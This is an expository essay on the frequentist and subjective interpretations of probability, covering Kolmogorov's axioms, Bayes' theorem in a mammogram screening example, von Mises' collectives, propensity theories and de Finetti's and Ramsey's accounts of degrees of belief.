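# Probability as degree of belief and as long-run frequency, and what being a Bayesian commits a statistician to

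## What do the probability axioms settle, and what do they leave open?

Probability theory assigns numbers from 0 to 1 to uncertain events, and statistics uses those numbers to draw conclusions from data. Statisticians agree on almost all of the mathematics but disagree about what the numbers refer to. This disagreement accompanies a division of the profession into two broad schools, frequentist and Bayesian.

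On the frequentist interpretation, "the probability of heads is one half" means that in a long run of tosses about half land heads. This is a claim about a coin and a way of tossing it, and a long enough series of tosses could discredit it. On the subjective interpretation, the statement means that a particular person is exactly as confident of heads as of tails. It describes that person's state of mind, and someone else looking at the same coin might have a different one. But if the frequentist and the subjectivist both think that one toss has no bearing on the next, both will multiply one half by one half and put the probability of two heads in a row at one quarter.

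An interpretation of probability is an account of what a probability refers to, as distinct from the rules it obeys. The American statistician Leonard Savage thought nearly all the disagreement was about interpretation. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954), he compared the dispute over what probability is to the Tower of Babel, but found that almost everyone agreed on its purely mathematical properties.

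### The rules

Andrey Kolmogorov, a Russian mathematician, gave those properties their standard form in a short book of 1933. He wanted to build the theory from axioms "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra", a remark that appears in MacTutor's *Quotations Andrey Kolmogorov*. His starting point is a set, Ω (omega), which contains every possible outcome of whatever is under study. For one throw of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a subset of Ω, so "the die lands even" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. A function P then attaches a number to each event. P counts as a probability function if it satisfies three axioms, here in the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002):

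- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A. No event has a negative probability.
- P(Ω) = 1. Some outcome in the set is certain to occur.
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen. The probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Kolmogorov also extended the addition rule to infinite sequences of events, a step that remains controversial. The finite rule is enough to prove several basic results. The impossible event, the empty set ∅, has no outcome in common with Ω, so P(Ω) + P(∅) = P(Ω), and therefore P(∅) = 0. An event and its opposite together make up Ω, so their probabilities sum to 1.

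One definition completes the kit. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A:

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

With a fair die, the probability of a 1 given that the die lands odd is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Now write the definition twice, once for A given B and once for B given A, and multiply out:

P(A | B) P(B) = P(A ∩ B) = P(B | A) P(A),

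so P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B).

The last line is Bayes' theorem. Its derivation assumes nothing about belief or frequency, so anyone who accepts the definition of conditional probability must also accept the theorem.

### A screening test

The theorem is useful when somebody knows how probable the evidence is given a cause, and wants to know how probable the cause is given the evidence. Medical screening is the standard example. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes a problem he gave to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. In a certain region, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive with probability 90% if a woman has breast cancer, and with probability 9% if she does not. If a woman tests positive, what is the chance that she has breast cancer?

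Sixty per cent of the gynaecologists chose an answer between 80% and 90%, and another 19% chose 1%. Write D for the disease and + for a positive result. A woman can test positive with the disease or without it, and the addition rule combines the two routes:

P(+) = (0.90 × 0.01) + (0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 + 0.0891 = 0.0981

P(D | +) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092, or 9.2%.

Mistaking P(+ | D) for P(D | +) gives an answer near 90%. Gigerenzer's remedy is to restate the probabilities as counts of women. Of every 1,000 women, ten have breast cancer, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, about 89 test positive. So nine of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 9.2%. By the end of the session, 87% of the gynaecologists could do the conversion themselves.

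The head count also shows why using Bayes' theorem does not make someone a Bayesian. Every number in the calculation is a number or share of women, including the 1% prevalence used as P(D), so a frequentist can accept it. In an online argument, *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (2025), another participant called diagnostic testing "a pure Bayesian exercise". Norm Matloff, who describes himself as wholly frequentist on anything that affects the public, replied that it was entirely frequentist. He added that if the patients in a study do not represent the population, the analyst can try several prevalences. At a prevalence of 0.5% the answer to Gigerenzer's question falls to 4.8%, and at 2% it rises to 16.9%. For Matloff, the analysis stops being frequentist only when someone puts a probability distribution on the prevalence itself, and he accepts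 even that if earlier data justify the distribution.

### Nine successes in twelve trials

The screening problem included all its inputs. Statisticians more often lack one and use data to help find it. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin with an unknown success rate 12 times, counting heads as success, and gets 9 successes and 3 failures.

To say anything about it they need a statistical model, a set of assumptions about how the data arise that is exact enough to give every possible result a probability once the unknowns have values. The usual model here assumes that each toss succeeds with the same probability, θ (theta), and that no toss affects another. The unknown θ is the model's parameter, and it could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions any particular sequence of 9 successes and 3 failures has probability θ⁹(1−θ)³, because the probabilities of independent tosses multiply.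 Nine successes and three failures can fall in 220 different orders. If the plan was to make exactly 12 tosses, the probability of 9 successes is therefore

220 θ⁹(1−θ)³,

a case of the binomial formula that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, use as one of their standard examples.

If a statistician fixes θ and lets the number of successes vary, the formula (with 9 and 3 replaced by other counts) gives a probability distribution over the thirteen possible results, from no successes to twelve, and the thirteen probabilities sum to 1. If the statistician instead fixes the data at the 9 successes observed and lets θ vary, the formula is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter. The observed result has a probability of 5.4% if θ is 0.5, 25.8% if θ is 0.75, which is the maximum, and 8.5% if θ is 0.9. The data are nearly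 five times as probable under a coin with θ = 0.75 as under a fair one. The factor of 220 is the same for every θ, so it cancels from these comparisons, and statisticians usually drop it and write that the likelihood is proportional to θ⁹(1−θ)³.

The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each value of θ. It is not a probability distribution over θ, because the area under the curve 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ between 0 and 1 is 1/13 rather than 1. The 25.8% is the probability of the data if θ is 0.75, and reading it as the probability that θ is 0.75 repeats the gynaecologists' mistake.

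*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes that both schools use the likelihood. They disagree about what to do with it. Bayes' theorem can convert it into a probability for θ given the data only if θ already has a probability, which Bayesians call a prior. In the screening problem, the prevalence was the prior. For the bent coin, there is no corresponding frequency to look up unless the coin came from a well-studied batch of bent coins.

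### Why the axioms cannot choose

The axioms neither supply the missing number nor settle whether it exists. They determine some probabilities from others, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the only starting values they fix are 1 for the certain event and 0 for the impossible one. For the bent coin, probabilities of 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails satisfy all three axioms, as do 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.999 and 0.001. The axioms exclude only inconsistent assignments, such as 0.75 for heads and 0.5 for tails.

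The axioms also leave open what goes into Ω, which can be any non-empty set. A frequentist analysing the 12 tosses will fill it with the possible sequences of heads and tails and leave out θ, the coin's success rate, because they regard it as a constant that does not vary between occasions. A Bayesian will fill it with pairs, each made up of a value of θ and a sequence of tosses, so "θ is greater than one half" is an event and has a probability. Both constructions obey Kolmogorov's rules, so neither side can show that the other has made a mathematical error in the most visible dispute between the schools, which is whether a parameter can have a probability at all.

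A Bayesian can assign a probability distribution to θ even if θ has one fixed value, though people often suppose that θ must vary. *Bayesian inference* (2024) illustrates two readings of the same probability curve. On the frequentist reading, the curve is a histogram of the values a quantity takes over many replications. On the Bayesian reading, the quantity has one fixed but unknown value, and the curve spreads probability over the possibilities.

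The probability axioms do not explain what probability is, because quantities that are plainly not probabilities also satisfy them. Take a stick one metre long and let P of any piece be its length in metres. No piece has negative length, the whole has length 1, and two pieces that do not overlap have a combined length equal to the sum of their lengths. Mass also satisfies the axioms for a bag of sand that weighs one kilogram, as does the function that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. Mass is not a probability because it does not guide anyone's confidence or bets, or lead anyone to expect some events to happen more often than others, and the axioms require neither.

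In 1922, before Kolmogorov published his axioms, the Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky proposed calling the abstract numbers "valences" and treating probability as only one interpretation of the calculus that governs them. Recht's *Matters of Degree* (2026), a post from a course on forecasting, similarly uses separate labels for frequencies, beliefs and the bare mathematics. Proportions of marbles in an urn obey the axioms, which can be checked by counting. Degrees of belief can obey them too, but there is nothing to count, and it takes a further argument to show that a person's beliefs ought to obey them.

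Does that difference favour the frequentist? Kolmogorov may have thought so. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov’s Grundbegriffe*, examines the two pages in which the 1933 book, which readers often praise for its philosophical neutrality, connects the theory to experience. Kolmogorov's reasoning there starts from frequencies. Suppose that in n repetitions of an experiment A₁ happens m₁ times and A₂ happens m₂ times, and that they never happen together. Then one or the other happens m = m₁ + m₂ times, and

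m/n = m₁/n + m₂/n,

which makes it natural to require that probabilities add in the same way. As a motive for the axioms this is hard to fault. It establishes that frequencies obey the addition rule, and an exactly parallel argument establishes it for lengths of stick. To get from there to the conclusion that probabilities are frequencies, one would have to show that nothing else which obeys the rules deserves the name. That is an argument about the concept of probability, and the axioms belong to both parties in it.

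There are other interpretations of probability besides degree of belief and long-run frequency. On the classical interpretation, the probability of an event is the fraction of equally possible cases in which it occurs. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which one proposition supports another as a matter of logic, regardless of what anyone believes. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a given outcome. Adherents of any of these can say that the probability of heads is one half. Someone could add an axiom that fixes starting values, for instance that cases nobody has reason to distinguish get equal probabilities, but people who reject the interpretation behind that axiom will reject the axiom too.

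### Meaning and method

What a probability refers to is a separate question from what to infer from data, such as 9 successes in 12 trials. In frequentist inference, statisticians choose and judge methods by how they would perform over repeated samples. In Bayesian inference, they give unknowns a probability distribution and revise it with Bayes' theorem. People confuse the two questions partly because "frequentist" and "Bayesian" are used as answers to both.

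*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* traces the difference between Bayesian and frequentist statistics to the interpretation of probability, as do Sosa and colleagues. Savage explained how interpretation and method are connected. If only repeatable events have probabilities, then the probability that a given proposition is true is either meaningless or simply 1 or 0, depending on whether the proposition is true. Someone who accepts this cannot report that θ probably exceeds one half, and needs methods that do without such reports. A person who holds the frequentist interpretation therefore has reason to use frequentist inference wherever there is no population, like Gigerenzer's thousand women, in which to count frequencies.

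Bayesian inference does not require treating probability as degree of belief. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) defines frequentist inference as concerning the distribution of the data given the parameters, and Bayesian inference as concerning the distribution of the parameters given the data. Neither definition mentions belief, and the paper also gives Bayesian probabilities a frequentist reading. Suppose a factory makes bent coins, with known proportions of each degree of bend, and an inspector tosses every coin 12 times and sets aside those that give 9 successes. Bayes' theorem, with the factory's proportions as the prior distribution, gives the share of the set-aside coins that have any particular chance of success θ, so every probability in this Bayesian calculation is a frequency.

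Savage held that probability measures a particular person's confidence, and in 1954 he promised to justify frequentist techniques on that basis. In the preface to the later edition he called the promise rash and admitted that he had failed to find a justification for one technique after another. He now thought that many of the best-known ones could succeed only by accident and approximately. His verdict depends on a theory of rational choice that goes well beyond the three probability axioms, so a frequentist who rejects that theory has no reason to accept the verdict.

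## What does it mean to call a probability a long-run frequency?

In the simplest frequentist view, which philosophers now call finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute is the share of some finite group, the reference class, that actually has it. The bent coin landed heads in 9 of its 12 tosses, so on this view its probability of heads is 9/12, or 0.75. The English logician John Venn took this position in 1876. Discussing the proportions of boys and girls among births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Limiting frequentism replaces the actual share with the value that the share would approach if the trials went on for ever.

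### Finite frequentism

For finite frequencies, Kolmogorov's axioms are facts about counting. No outcome can occur a negative number of times. Each of the 12 tosses has some outcome, so the certain event has frequency 12/12. Counts of outcomes that never occur together add up, as in Kolmogorov's argument from frequencies. Conditional probability is the frequency within a smaller group. If 5 of the first 6 tosses landed heads, the frequency of heads given that a toss came in the first half is 5/6. The formula gives the same value, since 5/12 divided by 6/12 is 5/6.

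Finite frequentism gives implausible answers about coins. If someone tosses the bent coin a thirteenth time, its probability of heads must change to 10/13 if it lands heads or 9/13 if it lands tails, although the coin itself has not changed. No coin can be fair after an odd number of tosses. After a single toss, a coin's probability of heads is either 0 or 1, and a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, though a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. More tosses shrink the error without removing it. A fair coin has only about a 0.08% chance of landing heads exactly 500,000 times in a million tosses, so a finite frequentist would have to call nearly every such coin slightly bent. In *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, Alexander Pruss (2012) adds that quantum physics allows irrational probabilities, which no ratio of two counts can equal.

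Finite frequentism also yields probabilities where there seem to be none. Alan Hájek, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's article, puts himself in a class with the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle on Santa Monica beach. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, so relative to that class his probability of being under seven feet is one half. One half is the correct proportion, but it would be odd to call it a probability.

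Hájek (1996), in *"Mises Redux" — Redux*, assembled fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. The ones above seem to me decisive against it as a definition, because they all show it confusing a probability with the evidence for it. A frequency is evidence about a probability, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a temperature, and evidence can mislead. The arguments don't count against using frequencies to describe a finished population. If the question is what share of last year's positive mammograms came from women with cancer, the tally answers it completely.

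### Von Mises and the collective

Limiting frequentists let the trials run on without end. A number P is the limit of the relative frequency of heads if, for any margin around P, however narrow, there is a toss after which the running frequency never leaves that margin again. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked with sequences of this kind and excluded those that have no limit. Richard von Mises, an Austrian mathematician, wanted more than a limit. He defined probability only for what he called a collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions:

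- Convergence: the relative frequency of each attribute has a limit.
- Randomness: each attribute has the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a place selection picks out. A place selection is a rule, which someone could actually specify, for deciding whether to include the i-th outcome, using at most the outcomes before it.

The probability of an attribute in a collective is its limiting relative frequency there.

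A place selection works like a gambler's system for choosing which tosses to bet on. In the alternating sequence H, T, H, T, repeated forever, the frequency of heads has the limit one half, so the sequence meets the first condition. But a gambler who bets only on the odd-numbered tosses sees only heads, and one who bets only on tosses that follow a head sees only tails. The limit changes with the selection, so the sequence is not a collective. The rule "bet on every toss that lands heads" would select only heads from any sequence, but it is not a place selection, because it uses the outcome of the toss it is choosing.

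The randomness condition also implies the multiplication rule for independent tosses, which the model for the 12 tosses assumes. In a collective where heads has limit one half, half the tosses are heads. The tosses that immediately follow a head are a place selection, so half of those are heads too, and two heads in a row occur at a quarter of the positions. Convergence alone does not imply the rule, because in the alternating sequence heads also has frequency one half but two heads in a row never occur.

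Von Mises introduced his irregular sequences, or collectives, in 1919, but they had no precise definition for more than four decades, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey noted in *Mises redux* (1977). The difficulty was deciding what counts as a rule. If any list of positions counts, no sequence that mixes heads and tails in a fixed proportion can be a collective, since one of those lists names exactly the positions of the heads. The statistician Abraham Wald showed that collectives exist for any countable set of rules, as Vervoort (2026) reviews in *A unified interpretation of probability*. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church supplied a natural set, the rules that a mechanical computation can carry out, of which there are only countably many. So the old charge that the idea is incoherent fails. Some oddities remain, such as that a sequence of nothing but heads counts as a collective.

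### Where limits break the axioms

Frequencies in a finite number of trials satisfy the probability axioms, as can be checked by counting. If A and B never happen together, the frequency of "A or B" is the sum of their frequencies at every stage, so its limit is the sum of their limits, provided both exist. Kolmogorov's stronger rule, countable additivity, requires that for an infinite list of events, no two of which can happen together, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their probabilities.

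Limiting frequencies can violate this rule. If successive trials produce the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on, the number 7 turns up only once. Its frequency after n trials, once it has appeared, is 1/n, which shrinks towards 0. The same holds for every other number, so the probabilities of the individual numbers sum to 0. But every trial produces some whole number, so the event "some whole number" has frequency 1 throughout, and its probability is 1.

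Von Mises could reply that this orderly sequence is not a collective. In a post, Pruss (2010) gives a version of the problem that does not depend on order, and Hájek uses it too. Suppose we spin a pointer infinitely many times. It can stop at any angle, and each exact angle has probability 0. Let B be the set of angles at which it actually stops. B is countable, so countable additivity gives it probability 0. But every spin stops at an angle in B, so B has frequency 1. A frequentist can reasonably refuse to treat B as an event because the outcomes themselves define it, but this requires a rule for which sets count as events, and the frequencies do not provide one.

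The relative frequency of some events never approaches a limit. For example, as we count up from 1, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is 1 in 9 after nine numbers, 11 in 19 after 19, 11 in 99 after 99 and 111 in 199 after 199. It swings between about 11% and 56% forever.

Worse, two events can each have a limiting frequency while their joint occurrence has none. Let A be "the number is even", and let B be "the number is even if it begins with 1, and odd otherwise". Each contains every second number, except where the leading digit changes to or from 1, so each has limit one half. Both occur when the number is even and begins with 1. The frequency of that is 5.5% after 999 numbers and 27.8% after 1,999, and it keeps rising and falling without approaching a limit. Kolmogorov's theory assumes that if two events have probabilities, then so does their joint occurrence. Without a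 probability for the joint occurrence, the conditional probability of A given B is undefined.

How much the failure of countable additivity matters depends on how much of the mathematics one wants to keep. Frequentists who give it up are not alone, since the subjectivist Bruno de Finetti also rejected it, for his own reasons. But limiting frequentists often claim that their view explains why probabilities obey the rules, and it can't explain the full set of Kolmogorov's rules, which includes countable additivity.

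### Single cases, reference classes and the order of the tosses

In 2009 Hájek published fifteen more arguments, this time against the limiting view. Pruss defended a form of infinite frequentism against some of them, but conceded that fourteen of the fifteen were strong against the standard version.

Nobody tosses a coin infinitely often, so a claim about its long-run frequency must be about what the frequency would be if the tosses continued forever. Hájek considers a coin in his pocket that someone has tossed only once. For the tosses to continue forever, the coin must never wear out and there must always be someone to toss it, which may even require different laws of nature. It is not obvious that there is any fact about how such a series would turn out. The tosses that have happened don't help to settle it either, because changing any finite number of outcomes at the start of an infinite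 sequence leaves its limit unchanged. So 9 heads in 12 tosses are compatible with every limit from 0 to 1, as the results of a billion tosses would be.

Von Mises denied that a single toss has a probability. He held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Hájek replies that the phrase should then have no meaning for a million people either, because von Mises's collectives are infinite.

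Even where good frequencies exist, a person belongs to many groups, and their frequencies can differ. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 men aged fifty die within a year, compared with 2 in 1,000 non-smokers of that age and 9 in 1,000 men of that age with a certain heart condition. A fifty-year-old non-smoker with the heart condition belongs to all three groups, so these frequencies don't determine his probability of dying this year. Choosing a narrower group helps until there are too few records, and a group defined by everything about him contains only him, which brings back the problem of the single case. The 9.2% in the mammogram problem has the same limitation. It is correct for women in that region who test positive, but a particular woman's age and family history also place her in narrower groups, whose frequencies may differ.

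This is the reference class problem, and von Mises accepted its conclusion that probability is always relative to a collective. That is enough for an insurer, which prices policies for a group and needs the group's rate, but it doesn't give the man a probability of his own. Other interpretations may face a similar difficulty. A subjectivist can use everything they know about the man, but still has to judge what probability those facts together support when there are no records for that combination.

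A limit also depends on the order of the outcomes. In the alternating sequence H, T, H, T, and so on, the relative frequency of heads has limit 1/2. We can reorder the same tosses by repeatedly taking the next two heads and then the next tail, which gives H, H, T, H, H, T, and so on. Because the heads never run out, every toss in the original list appears exactly once in the new one, but the limit is now 2/3.

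The natural answer is that the order in time is the real one. Hájek has an example against this, which Vervoort describes and disputes. Someone tosses a coin on a train that shuttles along an east-west track. In order of time the results run H, H, T, H, H, T, and so on, so the relative frequency of heads tends to 2/3. In order of position from west to east they run H, T, H, T, and so on, so it tends to 1/2. Vervoort replies that frequentists attach probabilities to real experimental series, which unfold in time, and that results this regular must come from a deterministic mechanism.

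I find the second half of the reply stronger than the first. To turn 1/2 into 2/3 by the shuffle above, one has to look at the results to find the next heads, and von Mises did not allow place selections to do that. An order chosen without knowing the results would be very unlikely to change the limit of an irregular sequence. But "very unlikely" is itself a probability, and frequentists face the same difficulty when they appeal to the law of large numbers.

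### The law of large numbers

Many introductions to statistics justify the frequency interpretation with this theorem. If tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ, the probability that the relative frequency of heads lies within any chosen margin of θ approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. For a fair coin, the probability that the frequency lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 61% with 12 tosses, 96% with 100, and over 99.9999% with 1,000. One might then define the probability of heads as the number that the frequency almost certainly approaches.

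The definition is circular, because "almost certainly" means "with probability close to 1". The frequentist could read the 96% as a frequency as well, so that in a long run of series of 100 tosses each, about 96% of the series would give a frequency between 0.4 and 0.6. But a long run of series could also turn out untypically, and to call that improbable, the frequentist needs a long run of long runs. The theorem's premises also involve probability, since two tosses are independent when the probability of both results is the product of their separate probabilities.

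Von Mises avoided the circle by assuming convergence as an axiom rather than deriving it. By his definition, a fair coin cannot land heads forever, whereas in the usual mathematics that outcome has probability 0 but is not impossible. Kolmogorov took a third approach. In the passage of his 1933 book that connects the axioms with experience, which Vervoort quotes, he wrote that one can be "practically certain" that the frequency in many repetitions will differ only very slightly from the probability. He did not define practical certainty. This is honest, and it describes how scientists proceed, but practical certainty looks a good deal like a very high degree of belief.

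### Propensities

On the propensity interpretation, frequencies are evidence of a physical tendency that causes them, and probability is that tendency rather than the frequencies themselves. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property comparable to a person's habit, that would show fully only in an endless series of throws. Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s and placed the property in the whole arrangement for throwing, not just in the die. On this view, a coin that is melted down after a single toss can still have had a propensity of one half to land heads, and a run of tosses can have a frequency far from the coin's probability without contradiction.

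The philosopher of science Donald Gillies distinguishes two kinds of propensity theory. In a long-run theory, repeatable conditions have a tendency to produce frequencies close to the probability over many repetitions. For example, a fair die has a very strong tendency to show a three in about one sixth of a long series of throws. In a single-case theory, the die has a weak tendency, of strength one sixth, to show a three on a particular throw.

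Popper wanted to make sense of the probability that a particular radium atom will decay, and only the single-case theory does so directly. Gillies objects that statements about single-case propensities are untestable, since any test involves a series. Critics of both kinds of propensity theory add that "propensity" may only name what needed explaining, as when Molière's doctor explains that opium causes sleep by its power of causing sleep. Vervoort sees no relevant difference between the atom and a die, because physicists assign a decay probability to one atom only after measuring many.

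Bayes' theorem raises another difficulty for propensities, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985. A tumour has some tendency to produce a positive mammogram, but the mammogram has no tendency to produce the tumour, which was there first. Yet the theorem turns the probability of a positive result given cancer into a probability of cancer given a positive result, 9.2% in the earlier example. That number makes sense as a frequency but seems to make none as a propensity. Some propensity theorists have responded by proposing a different calculus for causal tendencies. It may be simpler to say that propensities explain some physical probabilities, but that many useful probabilities are not propensities.

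### Frequencies inside a model

The statistician Christian Hennig interprets probability as long-run frequency without claiming that the infinite sequences exist. His *Frequentism-as-model* (2020) treats a probability as the limiting relative frequency in an idealised endless repetition that belongs to the model. To say that θ is 0.75 is to think of the tosses, for the time being, as if a process with that limiting frequency had generated them. It does not commit anyone to believing that such a process exists or that the coin would survive an infinite number of tosses. In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), Hennig and the statistician Andrew Gelman observe that most of Hájek's criticisms concern a belief in the existence of limits that are impossible in the real world. Someone who doesn't hold that belief can accept those criticisms and still interpret probability as Hennig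 does.

A model in Hennig's sense still has to be checked against data. It gives probabilities to finite sequences, so a statistician can ask whether the observed sequence is typical of those the model produces, and can simulate as many as needed for comparison. The answer depends on which feature of the sequences is compared. Under the usual model for the 12 tosses, all 220 orders of 9 heads and 3 tails are equally probable, so nine heads followed by three tails is as probable as any more mixed order. But a statistician who suspects that the coin changed during the experiment will look at how the results cluster. Only 2 of the 220 orders, or 0.9%, keep all the heads together and all the tails together, so by that criterion the clustered sequence is untypical and the model looks doubtful. Hennig acknowledges that the researcher chooses the criterion, and that the purpose of the analysis should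 guide the choice.

The view escapes Hájek's objections partly because it is less ambitious. Hennig cannot point to a fact about a coin that makes its probability of heads 0.75, only to a model that has or has not proved useful. He quotes the statistician Laurie Davies, who believes that a water sample contains a true but unknown amount of copper but does not believe in a true but unknown parameter value. Many frequentists would find this hard to accept, since they speak of θ as a constant that they are trying to estimate. Hennig replies that subjectivists are no better off. De Finetti argued that subjective probabilities are superior because objective ones do not exist, but Hennig points out that a set of exact numbers is also an idealisation of how anybody thinks. That seems right, and it weakens de Finetti's argument without giving the frequentist interpretation an advantage.

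Working statisticians reply, more modestly, that they never needed infinity. They need a procedure that somebody could repeat many times and an assurance about how it would perform. Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals rest on this idea. In a factory that tests a sample from every batch, the repetitions are real, and the objections about infinite sequences are irrelevant. Elsewhere, a repeatable procedure may be hard to find. Vervoort describes physicists who study oil droplets that bounce across a vibrating film. The droplets move with stable frequencies only if the vibration, the droplet size and the oil's viscosity all lie in narrow ranges, and finding those ranges can take weeks or even years.

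For a single set of data, though, the statistician has to say what would count as repeating the procedure. It could mean twelve more tosses of this coin, twelve tosses of another coin from the same mint, or twelve tosses of this coin by a different person, and these might have different long-run frequencies. This is the reference class problem again, but now it is a choice the statistician makes in describing the experiment. That is an improvement, because other people can see the choice and argue with it.

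### Can degrees of belief be restated as frequencies?

Louis Vervoort published a defence of von Mises in September 2026 that drops the infinite collective. In his account, an outcome has a probability only if the experiment can be repeated many times under the same conditions and the outcome's relative frequency then settles down to a constant within some precision δ. The probability is that frequency, to within δ. The conditions include whatever starts the experiment and whatever is used to observe the result. For a die, these are the throwing hand and the table.

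Bertrand's paradox, from 1888, shows why it helps to spell out the conditions. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Drawing the chord through two random points on the circle gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Vervoort thinks the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and most commentators now agree that it is ill-posed.

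Vervoort treats beliefs the same way. Suppose someone throws a die, and Alice has a fast camera that shows her the die just before it stops. Bob, who has no camera, gives a six the probability 1/6, while Alice gives it 0 or 1. A subjectivist would say they have different information about the same event, but Vervoort says they are dealing with different experiments, one with a camera and one without, each with its own frequency that a robot could measure.

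Vervoort's main test case comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading Bayesian. Eleven machines each fill a box with widgets. Ten of them produce one defective widget in 6, and the eleventh, the bad machine, produces one in 3. Someone picks a box at random, picks a widget from it and finds it defective. Jaynes treats the probability that the box came from the bad machine as the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. Vervoort has a robot repeat the picking many times. On average, in 66 rounds it picks each box 6 times and gets 2 defective widgets from the bad machine and 10 from the others. The bad machine accounts for 2 of the 12 defective widgets, or 1/6, which is Jaynes's answer.

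The translation is correct, but it is easy because Jaynes's problem comes with a population of boxes, like the factory's bent coins, and nobody disputes that Bayes' theorem applies to frequencies there. Cases without a population are harder, and Vervoort excludes them. He writes that it makes no sense to speak of the probability that a dictator starts a world war or that Newton's theory is right, because nobody can repeat the experiment. In his view, subjective interpretations have coherent content only where one can map their probabilities onto repeatable experiments, or at least test them indirectly. He calls the claim that every coherent subjective interpretation passes this test "still a conjecture", and supports it with examples he has examined. But the conjecture can hardly fail if "coherent" already means having such a mapping.

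His definition also has some of the older problems. He says that δ is typically of the order of one over the square root of the number of trials, which for 100 tosses is 0.1. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a frequency outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 about 3.5% of the time, and the definition would then assign it a probability that is wrong by more than δ. Saying that this seldom happens uses probability again. Vervoort compares δ to the measurement error in any physical quantity, which is partly fair, but physicists do not define a magnetic field as the reading on the instrument. When he wants the exact value, he goes back to the limit for infinitely many trials. He also drops von Mises' randomness condition as unnecessary, citing Gillies's proof that stable frequencies are enough to give Kolmogorov's axioms. They are not enough to give independence, as the alternating sequence shows,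 and without independence the formula 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ for the bent coin has no justification.

The proposal matters most for statistics in the case of that coin. If the coin came from a factory with good records, von Mises himself would have allowed a prior based on them. If someone bent it this morning, there are no such records. A subjectivist who gives θ a probability in that case is not merely redescribing a repeatable experiment, and Vervoort's account leaves out this use of probability without explaining it.

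## What does it mean to call a probability a degree of belief?

Someone who has just bent a coin has no record of its tosses, but may still be fairly confident that it will land heads. On the subjective interpretation, that confidence is the probability. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability "we really mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently turned this idea into a theory. They had to explain how a belief can have a degree, and why those degrees should obey the axioms of probability.

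### Putting a number on a belief

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the price she would put on a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the bent coin lands heads on its next toss and nothing if it lands tails. Ann names a price for the ticket, and someone else then decides whether she must buy or sell it at that price. If she expects heads but names 20p, the other person will buy the ticket from her cheaply. If she names 95p, she will probably have to buy it herself. Her best course is to name the price at which she does not mind whether she buys or sells, and that price is her probability for heads. If it is 70p, her probability is 0.7. The physicist D'Agostini (2000) argues in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* that a bet that can go either way has a moral role as well as a formal one, because it forces people to be honest.

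De Finetti's method does not require a repeatable event. A ticket can pay £1 if a particular dictator starts a war within ten years, so the method gives a probability to the kind of event that Vervoort excludes. It is harder to apply to the coin's success rate θ. Nobody will ever observe θ, so a ticket on "θ is greater than one half" would never pay out. De Finetti accepted this, and proved a theorem that lets a statistician replace opinions about θ with opinions about sequences of tosses.

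The price a person will accept for a bet also depends on things other than belief. Someone who needs £2 for the bus home may refuse to stake their last £2 even on terms they think generous. A bet can change the event it is about, as when a person who stakes a large sum on sleeping well lies awake worrying about the money. The winnings can also be worthless if the event happens. Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already observed that people may not bother about trifles. Some people have no single price. They might buy the heads ticket at 60p or less, sell it at 80p or more, and do nothing in between. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, the philosopher Weisberg could say only that his probability for snow in Toronto the next day, in February,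 lay between 0.05 and 0.5.

Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, starts from preferences instead of money. He begins with an event the person does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. Ann, who likes concerts more than books, can choose between two gambles. One gives her a concert if the coin lands heads and a book if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If she does not mind which gamble she gets, her probability for heads is one half. The coin can then be used to measure how much she wants things. If the concert is worth 1 and the book 0, a dinner she finds exactly as attractive as either gamble is worth 0.5, something she finds as attractive as an even gamble between the dinner and the concert is worth 0.75, and so on.

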